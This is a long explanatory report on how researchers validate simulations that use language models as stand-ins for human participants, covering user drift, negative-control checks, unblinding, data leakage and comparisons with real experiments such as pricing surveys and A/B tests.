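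Even those comparisons often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers who simulated social media platforms tended to check whether the posts read like real ones, although the effect of a feed depends much more on when users react and to whom. Most of the studies also ran their simulation only once, and none ran a sensitivity analysis to find out which settings drive the results.

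Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems worse, partly for reasons other than the opacity and randomness described earlier. The models often stereotype social groups. They also invent details, so an agent may recall an event that never happened to it. And they cost far more to run than simple rules, which discourages the repeated runs that validation requires. A traditional model can be useful despite being unrealistic if it is simple enough to explain something, as Schelling's grid is. Generative models lack that simplicity and have not been shown to be realistic.

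*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated people are too similar to one another. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 chose the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies reviewed, fewer than half checked how much the agents varied, and most of those found less variation than among people.

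When people influence one another, a simulation can get the average person right and still get the group's behavior wrong. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If everyone instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would start.

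Anthis and colleagues make the optimistic case in their 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They consider the main obstacles tractable and think researchers can already use the method for pilot and exploratory studies. This position is closer to the critics' than the title suggests. Taillandier and colleagues also accept exploratory work, provided that the pattern it finds persists across random seeds, reworded prompts and different models, and that data could prove it wrong. Larooij and Törnberg see one real advantage in language-model agents, which unlike the agents in Schelling's grid can perhaps do what people do: notice social patterns, name them and build institutions around them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better prompts, training and testing will turn an exploratory method into one that can support claims about people.

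### Replacing the language model with a simple rule

Researchers can test whether the language model contributes anything to a result by keeping the network, feed, timing and treatment the same but replacing every call to the model with a rule of one or two lines. Taillandier and colleagues argue that language models should be used to explain how something happens only if they improve on such minimal rules. Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the comparison. If all agents behave alike, researchers can often calculate the collective outcome without a simulation. For example, when everyone copies a random neighbour, they can derive how fast the population reaches consensus.

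In Shirani and Bayati's voting experiment, the rule might give users a fixed chance of becoming one step more likely to vote each time they see the banner. If turnout still rose gradually under this rule and little of the effect passed between contacts, the schedule and the feed would explain those findings, and the language model would account only for the size of the effect.

The naming game partly fails this test. Flint Ashery and colleagues plotted their results alongside those of a minimal mathematical model with no language model in it, and the two followed nearly the same path to agreement. Agreement alone therefore reveals little about language models. The preference for particular letters is more informative, because the minimal model produces it only if someone builds it into the agents.

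A simulation can pass the test without being more like people. The language model may differ from the rule because it captures something about people or because it has its own quirks, and only data from people can show which. Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect, for example, that the bias towards certain letters is specific to language models.

### When the population is made of AI agents

Researchers study such quirks in their own right when they want to know how AI agents themselves behave in groups. Companies and individuals now deploy agents that interact with one another. Moltbook, for example, is a social network for AI agents, and Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues have published an early analysis of its network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also concerns groups of agents, as does *The Energy Society* (2026), an environment for studying whether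 agents cooperate when their survival is at stake.

In this work, the simulated agents are no longer judged by their likeness to humans. Data leakage is also no longer an objection to the result, because if deployed agents were trained on the literature on coordination games, so were their copies in the simulator. The simulation can also be much closer to its target. A retailer that wants to know how its purchasing agent will bargain can put that agent, with the same instructions and tools, into a simulated market, which it could not do with a human buyer.

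The result may not transfer to deployed agents. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' populations, every agent ran on the same model, partners met at random, and nothing depended on which letter they chose. On a real network or market, agents run on different models, follow instructions from different owners and deal repeatedly with the same partners. Owners also replace the models. The threshold for overturning a convention varied greatly even within the Llama family, so a company would have to measure it again for each new model and for mixtures of old and new models.

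Watching a real network such as Moltbook avoids the artificial setting but brings back confounding. If agents in one community are more hostile than those in another, the cause may be the community's rules or the kind of owner who sends an agent there. The operator could separate these causes by assigning a rule to randomly chosen communities, and could then check whether a simulator had predicted the rule's effect.

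## Why can a randomised treatment still give a biased comparison between simulated users?

People who take part in an experiment already have an age, a past and habits, and the treatment can't change these. A simulated user starts with only the few facts in its persona. As the language model writes, it fills in the rest from the whole prompt, including the treatment. User drift happens when the treatment text suggests a certain kind of person, so that the treated users become, on average, different people from the control users even though both groups started with the same personas.

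*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this bias with an example in which a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to each of two health-coaching chatbots. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may end up playing a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the model may play someone less active. If the users of one chatbot report higher satisfaction, that chatbot may be better, or the model may have played people who are easier to please.

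Suppose athletes have an average satisfaction of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4, whichever chatbot they use, so the true effect is zero. The treatment, the technical chatbot, leads the model to play an athlete 70% of the time, compared with 30% under control.

Treatment: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Control: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

The experiment shows an effect of 0.16, all of it from drift. If the technical chatbot lowered everybody's satisfaction by 0.1, the experiment would still show a gain of 0.06. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the groups only become different after assignment. Lin and colleagues put every persona through both conditions, which balances the stated attributes perfectly but does not remove the bias.

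In general terms, let A be the treatment, L the attributes stated in the persona, X all of the user's attributes, and Y the outcome. A trial on people measures

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | L)

while a simulated experiment measures

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L)

The trial and the simulation differ only in the population they average over, which is fixed in the trial but depends on the treatment in the simulation. Lin and colleagues show that the observed effect is the true effect plus a selection bias, the difference that the change of population would make by itself.

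Models behave this way because they were trained on ordinary text, in which what happens to people depends partly on who they are. For example, people who discuss training zones with a coach are more likely to be athletes, so the conversation is evidence about the person. A conversation that an experimenter assigns at random is not, but an ordinary prompt doesn't include the fact that the assignment was random.

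*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a similar error in models that act. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains it with a model that learns from records of an expert who knows which of several boxes holds a prize. Because the expert always opens the box with the prize, the model can wrongly treat its own later choice of a box as evidence that the prize is inside. Treating that choice as an intervention, which carries no information about hidden facts, corrects the error.

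The 0.16 correctly measures the effect of the technical chatbot's text within this simulator. But it would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot makes a given user more satisfied, which is what a company would want to know.

### Prices and imagined shoppers

The first detailed evidence of the problem came from a marketing study, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025; first posted in 2023). Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times at each price whether a customer would buy the product. They also recruited 1,000 people chosen to represent the US population, excluded nine who failed attention checks, and asked the rest about the same products at random prices.

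People bought less as the price rose, but simulated customers first bought more and then less. This pattern remained even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training data.

To find out what else changed with the price, they had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. At higher prices, the model's answers gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand, and a longer time before the product expired. These details vary with price in real shops, because an expensive shop charges more for everything and a heavily reduced product may be about to go off. In an experiment, they should stay the same when the price changes.

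The pattern fits the strange demand curve, because a high price deters buyers less if everything else is expensive too, and a very low price is less attractive on food that is about to expire. But Gui and Toubia measured the imagined details and the purchases in separate prompts, so their results do not show how much of the curve's shape comes from drift. The curve may also look strange simply because GPT-4o-mini is bad at predicting purchases.

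The feed experiment at the start of this report could go wrong in the same way. A real platform chooses posts partly from what a user has clicked on before, so a feed with little partisan contempt suggests a user who does not seek it out. A model given that feed may simulate a more moderate person, who would have written fewer hostile replies with either feed.

### Questions that the treatment should not affect

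A researcher cannot look up which person the model is simulating, but can ask the model about that person. Lin and colleagues do this with a negative control outcome, a term from epidemiology for a variable that the treatment cannot affect but that depends on the person's hidden attributes. For example, reading a paragraph about immigration does not change a person's race, so if simulated users report different races after reading different paragraphs, the two groups no longer represent the same population.

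They measure the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

Suppose 50% of treated users say they are Republicans, 30% Democrats and 20% independents, while the figures for the control group are 30%, 50% and 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, so a fifth of one group would have to change their answer for the groups to match.

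Lin and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, simulated users read either a statement in favour of strict border security or one about what immigrants contribute, and then said how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. The users' personas gave only the age and sex of real survey respondents. The negative controls were citizenship, race, party, political ideology and the priority of five other issues. In the other two experiments, a chatbot praised or criticised a book or a film, and the users said how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no answer could influence another.

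For most of the six models, 100 personas went through 30 trials in each condition. In the immigration experiment, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between the two conditions. The difference was similar for most models but much larger for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. In the book and film experiments, drift varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Gemma-3-4B showed very little drift in the film experiment.

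Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a whole person from a few clues. This fits the film results and a check in which the two models with little drift were also the worst at remembering their personas after a conversation. It doesn't fit the immigration results, where the smallest model drifted most. If they are right, stronger models will not solve the problem.

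Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the distances also need a baseline, but they do not supply one. A distance cannot be negative, so chance variation always pushes it upwards. For a yes-or-no question on which users split evenly, 30 trials per condition give an average distance of about 0.10 when there is no drift. With only five trials per condition, as for Gemini 3 Flash, the average is about 0.25. Averaging over many personas does not remove this error. A researcher can estimate it by splitting the control trials in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

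Some of the controls are also better than others. The border-security statement mentions national security, and a real reader might well rate terrorism as more urgent after reading it, so a shift on that question could be an ordinary effect of the treatment. Questions about race and citizenship avoid this problem but may miss the attributes that matter. In the book experiment, some models' demographic answers hardly moved, yet the estimated effect kept changing as Lin and colleagues added detail to the personas. A small distance on a question that misses the relevant attributes is therefore weak evidence that the users stayed the same.

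### Adding detail to the persona

The obvious remedy is to leave the model less to fill in. Lin and colleagues do this with an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. Run both conditions and measure the drift on the negative controls.
2. If it is above a chosen limit, ask the simulated users in both conditions about a few further attributes.
3. For each persona, pool the answers from the two conditions, pick one at random, and add it to the persona.
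4. Start again from the beginning, with the same longer persona in both conditions.

In the chatbot example, the researcher would ask the simulated users whether they train regularly. About 70% would say yes under treatment and 30% under control, so about half of the pooled answers would be yes. If the researcher then specifies that half the users in each condition are athletes, satisfaction averages 0.6 in both and the false effect disappears. This assumes that the model's responses stay consistent with the stated attribute and that no other attribute drifts between conditions.

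However, the method itself produces the one-half share of athletes. If only a tenth of the company's customers are athletes, and athletes respond differently to the chatbots, the estimate will be wrong for the company even though it is free of drift. Lin and colleagues found that the make-up of their simulated population sometimes changed as they added attributes. A researcher who has real data on an attribute should probably use those data instead of the model's answers.

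The amount of drift depends heavily on which attributes the researcher adds. Lin and colleagues began with region, income, education and marital status, which personas usually contain. In the immigration experiment, these made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion and attendance at services then reduced it. The last 20 questions were closely related to the topic, such as whether the user's industry often employs immigrants, and they reduced the drift further before it levelled off. In the book and film experiments, adding attributes reduced the drift for many combinations of model and topic, but had little effect for GPT-OSS-20B.

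The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. An estimate can still be wrong after it settles. In the immigration experiment, the estimated effect for Gemini 3 Flash settled at zero, which Lin and colleagues attribute mainly to Google training the model to stay neutral on political subjects.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) also supports choosing attributes to suit the topic. Its simulated debaters changed their minds in the same way as matched human participants only when the researchers gave them realistic starting opinions.

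Adding a detail such as income to the prompt can influence a simulated user's choice. Adjusting for income in an ordinary study avoids this problem because the statistician does it after people have made their choices. Gui and Toubia saw the problem when they told simulated customers that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola. These customers then bought the Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often do not notice the rival's price.

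They measured the trade-off with a panel of people who had taken part in the same pricing study and answered many questions about themselves. They gave the model more and more of each person's answers. The error below is the average gap between the simulated and real shares of buyers for a product at a given price.

| Attributes in the persona | Latest addition | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographic details | 0.225 |
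| 15 | Attitude to spending money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Two measures of patience | 0.099 |
| 18 | Aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 21 | Skill with numbers | 0.171 |
| 25 | Environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one well-chosen attribute more than halved the error, but adding the next fifteen reversed most of that improvement. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. They tried only one order, so it is hard to tell whether the error rose because of the number of attributes or because of particular ones. The error also combines drift with every other inaccuracy in the simulation. Still, the table is a good argument against the common practice of making personas as detailed as possible.

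Attributes on which many people have no view pose a further difficulty. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed whether a simulated user liked or avoided risk and measured the effect on an unrelated choice, such as between a bright and a muted phone case. When nothing was said about colour, the risk-lovers leaned towards bright cases. Stating a clear colour preference almost stopped this, with at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios still showing a shift above the researchers' threshold across five models. Stating that the user had no colour preference left such a shift in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on the model. Giving the simulated users long life stories did not solve the problem either.

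The treatment here is a change in the persona rather than a message or a feed, but the consequence for an experiment is the same. Ren and colleagues asked simulated investors to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, with brochure colours that the prompt described as random. When the volatile fund had the bright brochure, the share choosing it was 95.0 percentage points higher among risk-loving investors than among cautious ones, averaged over the five models. When the colours were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the models accounted for nearly all of the gap between these two results.

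Two of those models correctly reported, at least 97% of the time, that the investor had no colour preference. A researcher who checked only whether the simulated users remembered their personas would therefore have found nothing wrong, so the check has to cover their choices.

Ren and colleagues also tried to remove the drift by blocking the model from drawing directly on the description of the user's attitude to risk while it compared the two colours. This cut the drift by 72% to 88%. But applying the same block to the investment-type questions removed about 97% of the intended effect of liking risk. The model apparently uses the same internal route for the intended effect and the drift.

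### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy because they think the problem starts with an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $8. Do you buy it?" can mean "What do customers do when they happen to find this price?" or "What would customers do if somebody set the price to this?" In causal notation, the answers are P(Y | D) and P(Y | do(D)), where D is the price and Y is the purchase decision. These answers differ but the prompt is the same, so no model can answer both questions correctly.

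This proof is sound, but it shows only that an ambiguous prompt must fail for one of the questions, not how well a model will answer a clear prompt.

To make the prompt clear, Gui and Toubia give up blinding, the practice of not telling participants how an experiment works so that they don't adjust their behaviour to what they think it is about. In their unblinded prompt, they state that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the draw. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% across the GPT models they tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included reasoning models.

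For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The first figure is worse than answering "50%" every time, which gives an average error of at most 0.5, and the second is still poor. Further training on the human answers helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained the model on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth.

| Training data | Blinded in training and testing | Unblinded in both |
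|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Human answers to the price survey | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| The survey plus Amazon purchase records | 0.233 | 0.120 |

The last row is the best evidence for unblinding. The Amazon records include purchases but not refusals, so they contain no useful information about how price affects demand. Training on them nearly doubled the blinded model's error but barely affected the unblinded model, presumably because its prompts distinguished experimental data from the rest.

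The comparison between the released models is harder to interpret, because the two prompts differ in more than blinding. The blinded prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers, which is a different task. The unblinded prompt also gives the range of prices, whose midpoint is the regular price, and the human respondents did not have that information. Varying these three changes separately would show which of them helps. Asking the unblinded model about past prices and rival brands would also help show whether the drift has gone.

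Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, reran the pricing task with four newer or larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Explaining the experimental design to the models was enough to bring their answers into line with people's. In two games where players had to work out what others knew or would do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason. Users of a social platform constantly respond to one another, so a platform experiment probably resembles the games more than the pricing task.

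### Models that recognise the experiment

Unblinding brings back the danger that blinding was meant to prevent, because it makes data leakage more likely. If the prompt reveals which experiment is being run, the model may reproduce the textbook result from its training data. This error biases the estimate towards what the researcher expected to find, whereas drift can bias it in either direction.

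*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six rules for simulated societies, one of which is that agents should not know the study's hypothesis, design or evaluation criteria. This rule contradicts Gui and Toubia's advice. The paper's September 2026 revision reports an audit of 576 published simulations. When given the instructions from these studies and asked what was being tested, six recent models answered correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in an earlier round.

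The paper concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the earlier round covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect a different set of experiments. Models also recognised most of the classic games but far fewer of the studies of crowds or group decisions. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays a participant.

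One of the paper's reruns suggests that models sometimes recognise the theory being tested and respond to fit it. The simulation involved friendships among three agents. Balance theory predicts that people will avoid combinations such as being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The original prompts listed who liked whom and asked each agent whether its new opinion of another would be positive or negative. With these prompts, 60.7% of the resulting groups were balanced, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4% when the agents had to pick up one another's attitudes from conversation.

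But the new version also removed information, and an agent that isn't sure who its friends' enemies are can hardly keep the group balanced. The paper tries to separate the causes, attributing a fall of 14 percentage points to more varied personas and 26 to keeping agents unaware. The complete redesign lowered the share by 26.3 points, so these figures are probably cumulative, and unawareness would then account for about 12 points.

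A cleaner test changes only what the model is told about the study. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments with and without telling the model which experiment it was. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of the real participants' answers match theirs.

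| Model | Conformity, experiment not named | Conformity, experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, naming the experiment still produced 39.2% conformity, so the model was not only repeating a memorised example. The model showed a framing effect, in which preferences change depending on whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses, only when the prompt named the effect. Naming made no real difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The model never showed the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named it.

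Naming the study in the prompt can also change which answers a researcher gets to analyse. In a task where the model divided points between two groups of people, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8%. Comparing only the remaining answers would mean comparing two differently filtered samples, much as Li and colleagues did when they dropped their inactive users.

Bose's results do not refute Gui and Toubia, because the prompts in the two studies reveal different information. Bose's prompts name an effect, which reveals the expected result to anyone who knows the name. Gui and Toubia's prompt explains how the price was chosen but does not state the expected result. However, economics textbooks teach that demand falls as price rises, and the human data showed the same pattern. A model's answers would therefore have improved whether it reasoned correctly about a random price or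 repeated the textbook result. Bose's framing results show that such an improvement can be misleading. Naming the effect moved its size from 0.02 to 0.62, much closer to the human figure of about 0.50, apparently because the model was reproducing what it had learned.

An experiment in which people do not behave as the textbook predicts would separate the two explanations. If an unblinded model still matched the people, being told that the treatment was random would explain the match. Until someone runs such a test, the safest way to unblind the model is to tell it that the treatment was assigned at random, without naming the theory or the outcome of interest.

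For the company with the new feed, this would mean telling the model that the platform chose the order of posts at random, so the feed reveals nothing about the user. The persona would include the user's party and how often they had written hostile replies before, since these attributes are the most likely to drift. After showing the feed, the company would use separate calls to ask control questions about things the feed cannot have changed, such as age, schooling and past votes. It could then repeat the experiment without the sentence about random choice. If including the sentence stops the control answers from drifting and also shrinks the effect on hostile replies, drift probably produced part of the original effect. If including it changes the effect but not the control answers, the model may be responding to being told that it is in an experiment.

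## Do simulated effects match those measured on people?

The most direct way to check a simulated effect is to run the same experiment on people. Most such comparisons use surveys, short decision tasks or advertisements, where each participant answers alone and one participant's treatment cannot affect another. They leave out much of what happens on a social platform, but they isolate the question of whether a language model responds to a treatment as people do.

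### What researchers can compare

The loosest test is whether the treatment moves the outcome in the same direction in the simulation as in people. A simulation passes even if it shows a gain of 40 points where people show a gain of 4. Researchers also compare statistical significance, effect size, and the distribution of answers, such as the share of participants who choose each option. When a model plays specific real people, researchers can compare its answers with each person's own.

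A model can predict most individual decisions correctly and still get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose 100 people see an old advertisement and another 100 see a new one, and that 50 in the first group and 55 in the second buy the product. A model predicts 90 of the 100 decisions correctly in each group. If its ten errors in the first group are all non-buyers predicted to buy, it predicts 60 purchases there. If its ten errors in the second group are all buyers predicted not to buy, it predicts 45. The simulated effect of the new advertisement is then a loss of 15 purchases instead of a gain of 5.

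*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers validate such simulations and cites a less extreme case, in which predictions that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### The first large comparisons

For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample would, and estimated the effects by comparing its answers across conditions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as the predictions of human forecasters. They were too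 large on average, which the correlation does not show because it would stay the same if every simulated effect were multiplied by ten.

A model can also achieve a high correlation across 70 experiments by telling strong kinds of treatment from weak ones, even if it can't rank similar treatments within one experiment. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, also includes simulations of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. These lower correlations are the better guide for a company choosing among twenty feed designs, because its problem is more like a megastudy.

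Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management and compared the significance of the effects as well as their size. According to Hullman and colleagues, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people were significant in the simulation. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be no evidence of whether people show the effect, since it would turn up about equally often either way. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. The simulations also reproduced interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, less often than main effects. *The AI interviewer*, a study of interviews conducted by language models, reports that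 GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions.

Two other projects gave the model far more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,000 people in depth and had a model answer surveys as each of them. The interviewees also answered the surveys twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the model matched people's answers 85% as often as they repeated them. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of them scores 85%.

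Such scores also need a baseline. If 65% of people choose the most popular answer to each question, a forecaster who predicts that answer for everyone scores 81% on the same scale.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built similar "digital twins" of 2,058 people. The twins scored 88% on behavioural economics experiments but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. These results are compatible because a twin can predict most answers from a person's general views, which are the same in treatment and control.

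### Over-response and compressed variance

Two errors recur in these comparisons. One is over-response, in which a treatment changes simulated answers more than it changes people's. The other is compressed variance, in which simulated participants differ from one another less than people do. Hullman and colleagues list several studies that found compressed variance. In one of them, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on experiments from a large replication project in psychology.

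Both errors inflate an effect when researchers measure it in standard deviations, as they often do to compare experiments. Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, the standard deviation of answers is 1.5, and each condition has 100 participants.

| | Raw difference | Standard deviation | Standardised effect | Difference divided by its standard error |
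|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Compressed variance only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Over-response only | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 8.5 |

A value above about 2 in the last column counts as significant. Compressed variance alone makes this result significant, although the message moved simulated answers by exactly as much as it moved people's. This probably explains some of the false positives in Cui and colleagues' study. When a model's answers hardly vary, even a slight shift caused by a quirk of wording passes the test.

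The middle rows have the same standardised effect for different reasons, so researchers need the raw difference and the spread to know what went wrong. If over-response multiplies every effect by three, dividing by three corrects it, but researchers need data from people to find that factor. Compressed variance is harder to repair because it also removes the people with extreme views, on whom a treatment may work differently. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) describe this problem in product testing, where a decision may depend on how many customers strongly reject a product. To restore the extremes, they had the model answer as a sceptic, a moderate and an enthusiast for each simulated respondent. The spread of the answers then depends partly on how the researcher combines these three roles.

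Simulated users probably over-respond partly because little else competes with the treatment for their attention, which is the explanation Shirani and Bayati suggested for their inflated turnout effects.

### Sixty-seven marketing tests

Online companies run A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a page or feature. Several systems now try to simulate these tests, including AgentA/B (2025), which sends simulated shoppers to browse two versions of a website. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, criticise such systems in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) for not separating the sources of error in their estimates. They compared simulations with 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online retailer. Most of those tests had found small effects on the share of customers who clicked.

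For each test they simulated 1,000 customers, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part in it. The prompt contained the customer's profile, the banner or other material, and a question about whether the customer would click. In their example, the current banner offers free shipping on larger orders and the new one reads "Members save 20% today". They used a general-purpose model without further training.

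They split the total error into two parts:

simulated estimate − true effect = (simulator's effect − true effect) + (simulated estimate − simulator's effect)

The simulator's effect is the effect the simulation would show if it included every customer in the real test. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the model and the profiles. The second is the subsampling error, which comes from simulating only some customers. Suppose a banner raises clicks by 1% in reality, simulating every customer would show a 6% rise, and simulating 1,000 of them shows a 7% rise. The approximation error is then 5 points and the subsampling error is 1 point, so simulating more customers can remove only that 1 point.

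A profile omits a customer's mood or current intentions, which Hut and Masoero list as a source of approximation error. This omission matters less for the average effect than they suggest, because a simulator that gave the correct click rate for each type of profile would still get the average right, even if it could not tell which customers of that type were in the mood to buy.

Showing both versions to every simulated customer (a within-subject design) reduced the subsampling error, because each customer served as their own control and chance differences between two groups of customers no longer mattered. Standard errors fell by a factor of about 2.4, which would otherwise take nearly six times as many simulated customers. The design does not reduce approximation error, including any user drift. Sampling more heavily from groups whose behaviour varies more would improve estimates of clicks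 by only a few percent, but could make estimates of revenue two to five times as efficient.

On average, simulated effects missed the real ones by several times the size of the median real effect. Hut and Masoero also scored the simulator on three measures of direction and compared its scores with those of forecasts that use no information about the test.

| Measure | Simulator | Uninformed forecasts |
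|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 for a coin flip, 0.57 for always predicting a gain |
| Sign overlap | 0.70 | 0.66 for random confidence, 0.75 for always giving 50% |
| Launch alignment | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Sign overlap is the average of 1 − |p − q| over the tests, where p is the probability that the new version is better, estimated from the real test, and q is the same probability estimated from the simulation. If a noisy real test leaves p at 0.6, a simulator that gives q = 1 scores only 0.6, while a constant forecast of q = 0.5 scores 0.9. In the conference version of their paper, Hut and Masoero gave 0.50 as the floor for this measure and concluded that the simulator captured some signal about direction. In a revised version, they added the uninformed forecasts above and withdrew that conclusion.

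Sign accuracy is a little more encouraging. Hut and Masoero warn that the simulator tends to predict gains, which raises its score because most of the real effects were positive. But that tendency alone could not raise the score above 0.57, the result of always predicting a gain. The observed score of 0.70 is about two standard errors higher, so the simulator may have some ability to predict direction. The real tests are too noisy to confirm this, since two runs of the same test would agree on direction only 69% of the time.

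Launch alignment is the share of tests for which the simulated and real results lead to the same verdict: launch if the probability of a gain is above 0.66, harmful if it is below 0.33, and inconclusive if it is in between. The verdicts matched 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The simulator exaggerated effects, which made its probabilities too extreme, so few of its verdicts were inconclusive. Without the within-subject design, the verdicts matched no more often than chance.

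### Would a forecast of zero do as well?

Hut and Masoero reduced the exaggeration by calibrating the model's answers in two phases. They first simulated customers in the period before a test, showing the existing banner in both conditions and leaving the customers' real clicks out of the prompt. They compared the simulated clicks with the real ones to get a curve that converts the model's answers into realistic click rates. They then simulated the test itself and applied the same curve to the answers. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold after they subtracted the noise in the real results, so typical errors were about nine times smaller.

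The first phase contains no treatment, so a calibration curve fitted to it cannot show how customers respond to a new banner. Suppose 30% of simulated customers click on the old banner and 36% click on the new one. In the first phase, customers whom the simulator marked as clickers actually clicked 4% of the time, and the others clicked 2% of the time. The calibration therefore replaces each simulated click with 0.04 and each non-click with 0.02. The two rates become 2.60% and 2.72%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.12.

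In this example, calibration divides every effect by fifty. If the simulator could not distinguish clickers from other customers, both groups would get the same rate and every calibrated effect would be zero. These forecasts would still have small errors if the real effects were small. Calibration also divides the standard error by fifty, so the company would be no better informed about which banner wins.

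Hut and Masoero do not report how well a forecast of zero effect would have done. Such a forecast would match the 77-fold improvement if the uncalibrated errors were typically about nine times as large as the real effects. Across all 67 tests, the errors averaged several times the median real effect, so a forecast of zero would probably achieve much of the improvement.

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) did include this comparison. They simulated participants in two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and Ghana, with treatments that ranged from messages to cash payments. Official records showed who was vaccinated. They tested GPT-4o and four open models as released. They also trained the open models further on related trials and surveys, on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial, or on both. The table gives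 the typical error of the estimated treatment effects in percentage points, measured on participants excluded from the training data.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance in the human data could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

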